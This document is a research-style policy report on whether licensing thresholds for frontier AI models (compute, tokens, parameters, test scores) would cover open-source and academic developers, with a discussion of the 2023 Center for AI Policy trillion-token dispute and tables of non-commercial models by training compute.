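# Would licensing of frontier AI models reach open-source and academic developers? The evidence on who trains large models

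## What a licensing threshold measures, and who the open and academic developers are

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it by running it over a huge body of documents and, after each batch of predictions, adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers count the text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. The long initial training run produces a base model. Anyone with a copy of the base model's weights can then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, usually with far less computing.

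Since 2023, a number of legislators, researchers and company executives have wanted governments to decide who may build or publish the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee that year. In late 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it "a full-on licensing regime". Critics reply that licensing could disproportionately burden those with fewer resources. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* makes this argument and adds that licensing could impede useful safety research. How far the worry about burden is justified depends partly on where the licensing threshold is set and who trains models above it.

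### Permission and information

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, sort the main regulatory tools by what they demand of a developer. Disclosure requires developers to give information to the public, while registration requires them to give it to the government. Licensing authorises an activity that the law otherwise forbids, usually after an agency has reviewed the applicant at length. Neither disclosure nor registration requires permission, so both count here as disclosure duties, and "licensing" refers only to rules that make it unlawful to proceed without prior consent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so by this definition they impose disclosure duties.

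A rule can work as a licence without being called one. Guha and colleagues point out that pesticide "registration" in the United States is effectively a licence, because the agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before approving a product. A similar dispute arose over federal AI policy in 2026. The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use, and later that month OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of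 the administration, treats these steps together as licensing. On the strict definition, only the export controls come close, since OpenAI agreed to a request. The voluntary framework is hard to assess because the administration had not published it by October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

A licence can be required to train a model, hold its weights, or release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers licences for deployment and for development. A deployment licence resembles the rules for other high-risk activities, but it may come too late, because someone can steal or leak a model before its developer releases it. That is the argument for also requiring a development licence, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before the training run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*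 (2025) describes a version in which the developer must argue, before development starts, that the model will be safe to release.

Licensing the holding of a model gets less attention, though there are precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the possession of nuclear material as well as the construction of reactors, and Guha and colleagues report that Microsoft proposed licensing the data centres that host large models.

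The effect on people who publish models freely depends a good deal on which act requires a licence. If training requires one, a university group without a licence would have to stop before it had spent anything. If only release requires one, the group could still run experiments but couldn't publish the model, which is often the purpose of the project. Requiring a licence to hold weights would affect the most people, since thousands who trained nothing may have copies of a freely downloadable model.

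### The possible triggers

A licensing rule for frontier models needs a threshold, the value of some measure at which the rule begins to apply. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list possible measures: scores on standard tests, revenue, number of users, type of use, number of parameters, and the amount of computation used in training. Another is the number of training tokens, which was the measure in a dispute in 2023 over a trillion-token threshold.

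Computation is the measure that most existing thresholds use, so it's worth seeing where the numbers come from. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) accordingly puts the cost of this forward pass at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) puts the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward one, or 4 FLOP. Adding the two gives 6, so for a whole training run

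training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) uses the same constant, and *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) gets it by tripling the compute of a forward pass. The formula is an approximation that leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another. That work grows with passage length, so the formula somewhat underestimates the compute for models trained on long documents.

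Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, estimates compute this way, with a correction for the compute used to choose the experts.

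Here is the arithmetic for three models. The 70-billion-parameter row has the dimensions of Meta's largest Llama 2 model, for which Guha and colleagues cite 2 trillion training tokens. The mixture-of-experts row is hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, long training | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Large model, shorter training | 70 billion | 2 trillion | about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
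| Mixture of experts | 100 billion, 5 billion active | 10 trillion | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on over five times as much data as Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, but with about a quarter of the compute. A law that required a licence above 5 trillion training tokens would cover the small model's developer but not Meta, while a threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would do the reverse. The mixture-of-experts model would need a licence under the token rule, or under a rule starting at 50 billion total parameters, but not under the compute rule. A small model trained for a long time is an attractive project for a group with a modest budget because it costs little to run and other people can use it on ordinary machines. A token threshold is therefore likely to cover more academic developers than a compute threshold that looks equally strict to a layman.

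*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the case for basing a threshold on compute. Compute correlates with what a model can do. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours a cloud company has billed. It is also expensive, so a high threshold should spare small companies, academics and individuals. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue, however, that compute is an increasingly poor proxy for danger, because more efficient designs and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) achieve the same ability with less compute. They also expect some developers to stay just below the threshold.

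People also disagree about which computation to count toward a model's training total. Most estimates include only the final run that produced the base model. The EU's AI Act counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well, so the same model can have two different totals.

Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, and the June 2026 executive order uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability as its trigger. But nobody can score a model before it exists, so a university group could spend its whole grant on a training run and only then learn that it needed a licence to release the result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds that thorough testing is expensive and has no agreed method. Guha and colleagues describe how scores can also be misleading, because a model may do well only when its training data contained the test questions, and a developer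 could tune a model to fail in order to avoid regulation.

A monetary threshold can measure the cost of a training run or the size of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour the latter and want statutes to cover large AI developers, whatever the model or use. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would similarly have licensed only platforms above a minimum number of users and volume of sales. A high revenue threshold protects non-commercial developers more directly than any other trigger, because they have little to sell, but it would also exempt any of them that trained a dangerous model.

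### The developers

In debates, the term "open source AI" covers groups with little in common, partly because "open" can mean different things. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer has also published the training data and code, so that others can study how it was made or try to reproduce it. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components, from hardware and data to the people who work on it, each of which can be more or less open. The simpler distinction between open-weight and fully open models is enough for counting developers.

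Many of the best-known open-weight models come from companies with commercial reasons for giving weights away. Meta released Llama, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its models, and Elon Musk's xAI released Grok. OpenAI followed in 2025. A licensing rule that covered Meta would reach an open-weight developer, but not the kind people usually have in mind when they worry about academic freedom.

The non-commercial developers are more varied. Some are non-profits with paid staff, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which publishes the fully open OLMo models. Universities also train models, often in partnership with a state-funded supercomputing centre that owns the machines. One such centre, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has also trained language models itself. Volunteer groups have organised online and relied on donated or publicly funded computing. EleutherAI began this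 way and later became a non-profit, and the BigScience project brought together researchers from many institutions to train the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer. These categories overlap, and in a joint project it may be unclear whether the licence applicant would have to be the university whose staff wrote the code or the centre that ran it.

By far the largest group only fine-tunes. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, already held over 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote, including many adaptations of other people's work. By the formula, fine-tuning all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model in the table. Common shortcuts adjust only a small set of added parameters and use even less compute. Hardly anyone in this group would cross a compute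 threshold through their own training. A licensing rule would affect them if it stopped the release of the base models they start from, or if the law added the base model's compute to theirs.

The low cost also makes the regulator's job harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites findings that many techniques applied after initial training, including fine-tuning, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The paper suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some requirements, because anyone can train them further and nobody can recall them after release. A lower threshold would be closer to the amount of compute that non-commercial developers use.

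### Now and later

We can count the open-source and academic developers a licensing rule would cover today by choosing a threshold, listing the models above it, and checking who trained them.

It is harder to say how many a rule would catch if it kept covering models of a given ability as they became cheaper to train. Training gets cheaper because the price of computing falls, so more groups can afford a run of any given size, and because algorithms improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal values mean roughly equal ability. If a new method halves the compute needed for some result, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the old one.

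*The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Three years at that pace makes four doublings, or a factor of 16. A licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have to fall to about 6 × 10^24 to keep covering models of the same ability. The article allows that regulators could instead raise or remove the threshold if defences improve or if models of that size turn out to be safe. A law could also set its threshold in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. So even if a bill's initial threshold would spare universities, regulators might have to lower it within a few years to a level that reaches them.

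## The 2023 dispute over a trillion-token threshold

Critics of an early licensing proposal made a rough count of this kind by hand. On August 28, 2023, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a new advocacy group in Washington, announced its plans for federal legislation. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) described a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware, and have emergency powers to shut down frontier development. Thomas Larsen, who ran CAIP, had previously done technical AI safety research, and the group said it wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction.

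CAIP also said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk, disputed this at length. During the argument, CAIP dropped one of its thresholds and reworded the claim.

### The triggers

CAIP called the models under the authority's control "frontier AI" and defined them by several triggers, including a trillion training tokens, a score of 70% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns about 25%), the number of parameters, and training cost. Larsen mentions a parameter threshold of 70 billion, while a critic uses the figure of 80 billion, objecting that many academic models have more parameters than that and are weaker than Llama 2. A commenter who wanted to keep only the cost trigger called $10 million a reasonable figure, and this was probably CAIP's own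 number.

The same commenter thought any one trigger was enough, and later writing by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) supports that reading. Its October 2023 response to two senators' licensing plan, *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, would treat a system as high risk if it passed any one threshold. Under such a rule, a small, cheap model with mediocre test scores would still count as frontier AI if its developer had trained it on enough text.

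### The seven models

One commenter on the Center for AI Policy announcement named seven families of models trained on at least a trillion tokens: Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder. The commenter wrote that the proposal would affect nearly every language model released in the previous six months.

The developers' published figures confirm the list, although four of the seven families also include a version below the threshold. The table gives the versions available when CAIP launched. "7B" means 7 billion parameters, "1T" means a trillion tokens, and compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

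| Family | Who trained it | Versions at 1T or more | Versions below 1T | Training compute at 1T or more (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 and 2 | Meta, a company | Llama 1: 7B and 13B at 1T, 33B and 65B at 1.4T; Llama 2: all at 2T | none | 4.2 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MPT | MosaicML, a company | 7B and 30B at 1T | 1B at 0.2T | 4.2 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi | 7B at 1.5T, 40B at 1T | 1B at 0.35T | 6.3 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^23 |
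| RedPajama-INCITE | Together, a company, with university partners | 7B at 1T | 3B at 0.8T | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| OpenLLaMA | Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley | 3B, 7B and 13B at 1T | early 7B preview at 0.2T | 1.8 × 10^22 to 7.8 × 10^22 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, a company | 7B at 2.2T | none | 9.2 × 10^22 |
| StarCoder | BigCode, a research collaboration led by two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | 15.5B at 1T | none | 9.3 × 10^22 |

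Ordinary companies trained three of the seven models, Llama, MPT and Qwen. Only OpenLLaMA, built by a few academics, and Falcon, which had government backing, came from clearly non-commercial developers. RedPajama and StarCoder are harder to classify. Together trained RedPajama on a US government supercomputer and worked with several universities, while BigCode, which developed StarCoder, was open to outside researchers but depended on its two corporate sponsors. A trillion-token rule would therefore have reached some academic work in 2023, though much of the "open source" development at this scale was corporate.

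Small changes in the rule's wording would have changed the count considerably. Many of these developers had stopped at a trillion tokens, presumably because it is a round number. If the threshold had been "more than a trillion" instead of "at least a trillion", it would not have covered MPT, OpenLLaMA, the larger Falcon model or the two smallest versions of the first Llama. RedPajama and StarCoder would have been borderline cases. Developers could also have stayed below the threshold by training on about 1% less data, which would have made little difference to their models.

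Which models a threshold covers also depends on whether the law counts the tokens in a dataset or the tokens a model processes in training. *open llms*, a public list of openly licensed models, puts StarCoder's dataset at 0.25 trillion tokens. BigCode trained the model on a trillion tokens by going through that data about four times. RedPajama's dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, more than its 7-billion-parameter model processed. A trillion-token threshold for dataset size would therefore have covered RedPajama but not StarCoder.

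The count also depends on when it was made. Willison noted in *OpenLLaMA* that the project's first release was trained on 200 billion tokens and that its team was promising a trillion-token version. The team had delivered that version by the time CAIP launched, so OpenLLaMA belonged on the list by August but not in May.

Llama 2's largest version took about 47 times as much compute to train as OpenLLaMA's smallest, yet the token trigger applied equally to both. None of the models in the table reached 10^24 FLOP, so a compute threshold of 10^26 would have been more than a hundred times too high to cover any of them. The list is therefore good evidence against a trillion-token trigger but weak evidence against licensing in general.

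The commenter was listing examples in an argument, and "nearly every" was an exaggeration. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released that spring, were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, and Stability AI's first StableLM models on 800 billion. The list also left out some models that qualified, such as Salesforce's XGen and the Chinese company Baichuan's first release. Nobody in the discussion tried to list every developer of language models, so we can't use it to work out what share of them CAIP's rule would have covered.

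Another critic's forecast has held up better than the claim about the previous six months. This commenter argued that developers would train small open models on as much text as possible, and that most of the open-source world would soon be using models trained on more than a trillion tokens. The commenter also put the image generator Stable Diffusion within a factor of ten of the threshold, which looks wrong. The commenter's own figures, 2 billion captioned images with slightly under 20 tokens per caption, give at most 40 billion tokens, or a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

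### Larsen's reasons for a low bar

When asked why the test threshold was 70%, Larsen said that a law needs a concrete definition and that none of the numbers marked the exact point at which models become dangerous. Larsen thought that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe. The aim was to give the authority legal power over any model that might be able to.

The figure came from Llama 2, which scored 68.9% on MMLU and which Larsen considered the best open model at the time. CAIP put the bar just above Llama 2 because regulating weaker models would achieve little when people could use Llama 2 instead, while a stronger model might serve as a starting point for building something dangerous. Larsen added that better open models would probably appear before any bill passed, and that CAIP could then raise the bar.

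This reasoning is sensible in itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the token trigger. A critic pointed out that all the Llama 2 models had more than a trillion training tokens, so CAIP's definition covered the model that Larsen had said there was little point in regulating. Larsen replied that the argument applied only to test scores, and that a stricter rule for data seemed reasonable because better algorithms would get more out of the same data. The premise about algorithms is right, but the reply amounts to requiring a licence from developers in 2023 because somebody with better methods might later do more with a trillion tokens.

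Several commenters thought 70% was too low. One said it was about the level of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, which millions of people were already using without any disaster. Another noted that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had already passed it. Larsen said the 70% threshold was deliberately set well before the point of catastrophe. Larsen also wanted to watch open models in particular because people could keep improving the best one even if governments tried to halt AI progress worldwide, and was reluctant to give up the government's power to prevent that.

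CAIP therefore intended some of the effect on open-source developers. It wanted the regulator to be able to stop them from advancing the best openly available model, and Larsen described this as a matter of safety. The critics objected to the rule's breadth, but a narrower definition could not have satisfied both sides if CAIP insisted on covering the next Llama.

A fixed test-score threshold would also soon have covered models of the size that university groups train, unless CAIP or the authority had kept raising it. In 2024 Alibaba released a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, that scores above 70% on MMLU and is small enough to run on a good home computer.

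### Who would have needed permission

Larsen's other replies, labeled as personal opinions, were about what would happen to a model once it met the definition.

Larsen wrote that the definition was wide because it described the models the authority would have legal power over, not the ones it would restrict. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the definition was bound to include some harmless models. This is a fair point about how many projects the government would have blocked, but it is less relevant to how many people would have needed permission. Even a university that got a licence would have had to fill in the forms, wait for an answer and plan its grant around a possible refusal.

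CAIP proposed to address the paperwork problem with a fast track for models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous. CAIP's October paper gives AI for autonomous transportation, demand forecasting and fraud detection as examples, all of which have a narrow purpose. OpenLLaMA and Falcon were general-purpose language models, so their developers could not have been confident of qualifying.

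Larsen also promised to exempt existing open-source models, conceding that it was impossible to put them "back in the box". The exemption would have protected everything on the critics' list, but not the same developers' next models, and Larsen said that the purpose was to avoid pushing the frontier of open-source AI. It is unclear how the exemption would have applied to somebody who fine-tuned an exempt model until it passed 70%, although Larsen did say that the rules would affect development on top of the large laboratories' models.

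The most significant offer was a system of tiers, in which developers of lower-tier models would have to report them but would not need a licence. But Larsen said only that CAIP planned to recommend this in future, and did not say where the tiers would begin, so nobody could work out how many non-commercial developers would still have needed a licence.

Critics doubted that an agency could administer such a broad definition well. One argued that an agency with thousands of models to approve would either examine each in detail and become hated, or approve them all without scrutiny. Another predicted that large companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business while independent developers stopped work and waited for permission. Nobody offered evidence for these guesses. A participant more sympathetic to CAIP asked why it was unreasonable to require a licence to fine-tune Llama 2. One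 reply was that such a rule would be impossible to enforce. If so, the law's reach would have been much smaller in practice than its wording suggested.

### What CAIP changed

Larsen accepted the criticism of the token trigger and removed it "for now". This took every model on the critics' list out of the proposal's scope, because no other trigger covered them. None of the base models on the list had more than about 70 billion parameters, and if Llama 2 was the best open model at 68.9%, none had passed the test threshold either. Their training costs were also too low to qualify. MosaicML said that its 7-billion-parameter MPT model cost about $200,000 to train. Meta reported 1.7 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 2, which would cost $3.4 million at a plausible rental price of $2 an hour.

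The parameter trigger remained, and it would have covered a different set of academic models. BigScience had trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on only about 0.37 trillion tokens, and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had trained the 130-billion-parameter GLM-130B on 0.4 trillion. Neither would have met the token trigger, but both were well above 80 billion parameters. In early September the Abu Dhabi institute released a Falcon model with 180 billion parameters. A critic also complained that the thresholds ignored sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, which can be large but fairly cheap and weak. Larsen offered to look for a way to exclude them, but was somewhat worried about creating a loophole. Larsen also knew of a collection with around 40 models above 70 billion parameters.

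CAIP also changed the disputed sentence. The new version named OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta as examples of the few laboratories the proposal would currently regulate, along with "people working with their models". CAIP said its original point still stood because most AI development involves small systems, such as image classifiers and tools for weather forecasting and medicine, which the definition would not cover.

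The critics gave the new wording some credit but said it still understated the proposal's reach. One called it a dodge because the complaint was about language models, but the new wording cited people who don't work on them and left out a large community of non-profit and independent developers who do. Another objected that "people working with their models" sounded like a small group when it meant many thousands of developers, researchers and hobbyists, including the makers of Llama 2's numerous derivatives. The same commenter said that about 2,000 of the 15,000 preprints posted that year in one artificial intelligence category appeared to be related to language models.

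That is around 13%, and it can support either side. If "AI developers" means everyone who works on AI, CAIP could be right that the vast majority would be unaffected, even if every language-model researcher needed a licence. If it means people who train or adapt language models, the claim was doubtful while the token trigger was in place. The figure is also a poor guide to how many people would apply for a licence, because most papers about language models come from people who test or adapt somebody else's, and very few involve training a new base model on a trillion tokens.

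One participant suspected that the argument about numbers was really about whether AI was dangerous enough to justify a powerful regulator, and that this gave critics a reason to stress the proposal's burdens and CAIP a reason to play them down. That seems right, and it's a reason to check both sides' figures. The figures are still useful, because even someone who accepts the danger needs to know whom a rule would burden.

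### Other thresholds, and the token count today

Commenters suggested several replacements. One proposed a threshold set as a percentage of the best current model's performance, which a government agency would revise every year. This would keep the rule aimed at the leading developers, but it would also stop covering models of a given ability as the leaders improved. That makes sense only if a model becomes less dangerous once better ones exist. Another commenter proposed covering any organisation that spends more than $100 million on computing for AI research, which would include all the large laboratories and almost no universities. A third suggested using effective compute, and a fourth argued that any rule that worked would have to cover many developers.

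CAIP took up part of this advice. In its October paper, it called for the authority to adjust the thresholds as algorithms become more efficient, and mentioned effective compute as one possible approach. The following year, CAIP turned its ideas into a full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, presented in its *Release*.

Since then, token counts have become even less useful for telling frontier laboratories from other developers. Developers now file summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act, choosing one of three size bands for text. Maynard compared the filings for 11 models and found six in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens. The six include Google's Gemini 3 Pro family and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but also two open models, Apertus-70B, which Swiss public universities helped to build, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which has only 3 billion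 parameters. Even a threshold ten times as high as CAIP's would cover both open models along with Google's and OpenAI's.

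## Developers' own reports: non-commercial models trained on a trillion or more tokens

Only two developers on the critics' 2023 list, a group at Berkeley and the Abu Dhabi institute that made Falcon, were clearly non-commercial. By late 2026, at least a dozen non-commercial developers had trained a model on a trillion or more tokens and released it. The compute they used varied much more than the amount of text they trained on, and none of the models listed below reached 10^25 FLOP.

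### What counts

The count includes a model if it is a new base model that its developer trained on at least a trillion tokens, anyone can download the weights, and a non-commercial developer led the project. Companies often help with these projects, and their help does not exclude a model.

The first condition excludes some large releases, such as the six Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026), which have up to 375 billion parameters. Their developers made each one by further training a model from the K2-Horizon family, which is already on the list, so including Jais 3 would count the same original training twice.

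The total is a lower bound, because no complete public register of such models exists and a search is more likely to find the well-known ones. China is probably the largest gap. The dozen includes Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute that has trained several of its InternLM models on more than a trillion tokens, but the tables below aren't meant to cover Chinese laboratories. The count also leaves out any university that trained a large model and kept the weights private.

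### Five projects with detailed reports

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of the model, both trained on 15 trillion tokens from over 1,800 languages.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has trained more large models than any other university covered here. Its K2 models belong to the LLM360 project, which publishes the full record of how it trains its models. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six more, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

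The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, released its latest family of fully open models in late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts and running times for each stage of training.

Two other developers are European consortia. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) comes from a team led from Lisbon, with partners at several companies and at universities in France, Britain and the United States. German research institutes, universities and a few small companies built Soofi S with money from the country's economics ministry. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) have promised in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* to release the weights, so Soofi S is listed provisionally in the table and not counted in the totals.

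The table uses the formula from the first section, 6 × active parameters × tokens. The token figures include mid-training, a later stage in which developers continue the original training on more carefully chosen text, but not the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. The last column gives the highest of four possible thresholds (10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP) that each model exceeds.

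| Model | Developer | Country | Sector | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Switzerland | Universities and public supercomputing centre | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 32.2B | 23.8T | 4.6 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
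| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 376B, 23.6B active | 17T | 2.4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | United States | Non-profit | 32B | 5.8T | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 6.9B | 23.8T | 9.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Apertus 8B | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Switzerland | Universities and public supercomputing centre | 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
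| K2-Horizon 36B | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 36.2B, 4.7B active | 23.8T | 6.7 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-22B | Lisbon-led consortium | Portugal and others | Universities with companies | 22.6B | 4T | 5.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 3.8B | 23.8T | 5.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Soofi S (weights promised) | Soofi consortium | Germany | Institutes and universities with companies | 31.6B, 3.2B active | 26.7T | 5.1 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
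| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | United States | Non-profit | 7B | 6.1T | 2.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-9B | Lisbon-led consortium | Portugal and others | Universities with companies | 9.2B | 4T | 2.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | MBZUAI | United Arab Emirates | University | 0.9B | 5.6T | 3.0 × 10^22 | none |

Excluding Soofi S, there are 13 released models from four developers, all trained on far more than a trillion tokens. Even the smallest K2-Horizon model, which MBZUAI designed to run on a phone, was trained on more than five trillion. Soofi S was trained on the most text of all, but its training took less than a tenth of the compute used for Apertus 70B.

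K2-Horizon also shows that a release can happen in stages. MBZUAI (2026) announced on September 3 that every model came with its weights, code and training data. The download page for the largest one, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, at one point offered only the final weights and listed the rest as coming later. The technical report in November linked to all of it. The final weights are enough for this count, but a law that exempted only fully open models would need to set a deadline for publishing everything else.

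### Cases where the counting rule matters

Whether K2-Horizon 7B reaches the 10^24 FLOP threshold depends on which parameters are counted. It comes out just below the threshold using its developers' figure of 6.9 billion parameters, which leaves out the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back again. But the output layer performs computation for every token, and adding its parameters, about a billion, brings the total to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For Apertus 70B, Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 7% above the result of the simple formula.

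The choice between total and active parameters matters much more. The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model is the largest in the table by total size, and MBZUAI advertised the fleet on that basis, but it took only about a third as much compute as Apertus 70B. If a statute mistakenly used total parameters in the formula, the same training run would count as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would push MBZUAI well above a 10^25 threshold.

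No single MBZUAI model reaches 10^25 FLOP, but a law that applied that threshold to a developer's combined training runs would cover the university. The six K2-Horizon models together took about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding K2-V2 brings MBZUAI's total to about 1.6 × 10^25.

Synthetic data raises a smaller problem. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind K2-Horizon are text that other models wrote. If a 32-billion-parameter model had written all of it, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the text would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting this compute, as the EU's AI Act does, would add about 14% to the 32-billion-parameter model's total. But four of the K2-Horizon models share the same text, so a law that counts it would also need a rule for whether the full amount applies to each of them.

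### Other developers

At least six more non-commercial developers meet the conditions. The table below lists one model from each, with figures rounded from what the developers have published. The figures are precise enough to show a model's order of magnitude, but not to rank it against models with similar figures.

| Model | Developer | Country | Sector | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold exceeded |
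|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | State research centre | 180B | 3.5T | 3.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| ALIA-40B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spain | Public supercomputing centre | 40B | 9.4T | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | National Institute of Informatics | Japan | Public research institute | 172B | 2.1T | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
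| Marin 32B | Marin project | United States | University project, now mainly a non-profit | 32B | 6.4T | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Comma v0.1 | EleutherAI and partners | United States | Non-profit | 7B | 2T | 8.4 × 10^22 | none |
| TinyLlama | Singapore University of Technology and Design | Singapore | University | 1.1B | 3T | 2.0 × 10^22 | none |

Falcon is the most debatable entry. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, as funded by the Abu Dhabi government. The institute has much more money than a university department, and people who worry about licensing's effect on academic freedom may not have it in mind. Without Falcon, the list would still include MBZUAI from the United Arab Emirates.

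According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Marin started at Stanford in 2024, and a non-profit called Open Athena now does most of the development, with contributions from volunteers. If a licence belonged to a named institution, Marin would presumably have had to transfer it or apply for a new one partway through the project.

Several of these groups have trained other models that would qualify. For example, the Barcelona centre trained its 7-billion-parameter Salamandra on nearly 13 trillion tokens, and LLM360 trained its first K2 model, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion. Listing every version would make the tables much longer without adding developers, who would be the ones applying for licences.

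### How far below 10^25 and 10^26

Seven of the ten developers in the totals have at least one model above 10^24 FLOP, and together they have nine. The seven are MBZUAI, Ai2, the Swiss group, the Abu Dhabi institute, the Barcelona centre, the Japanese institute and Marin. The worldwide number of such developers is certainly somewhat larger, but it seems very unlikely to reach the hundreds.

Lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would add only the EuroLLM consortium to the seven, plus Soofi once its weights are released. The true number of additions is probably higher, because projects of this size are cheaper and attract less notice than the largest ones, so the tables are likely to miss more of them. Comma and TinyLlama would fall below even this threshold, although a trillion-token rule would cover both.

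No model in either table reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Apertus 70B used the most, at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP by its developers' estimate, though K2-V2 is level with it under the simple formula. That is about two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP and one-fifteenth of 10^26.

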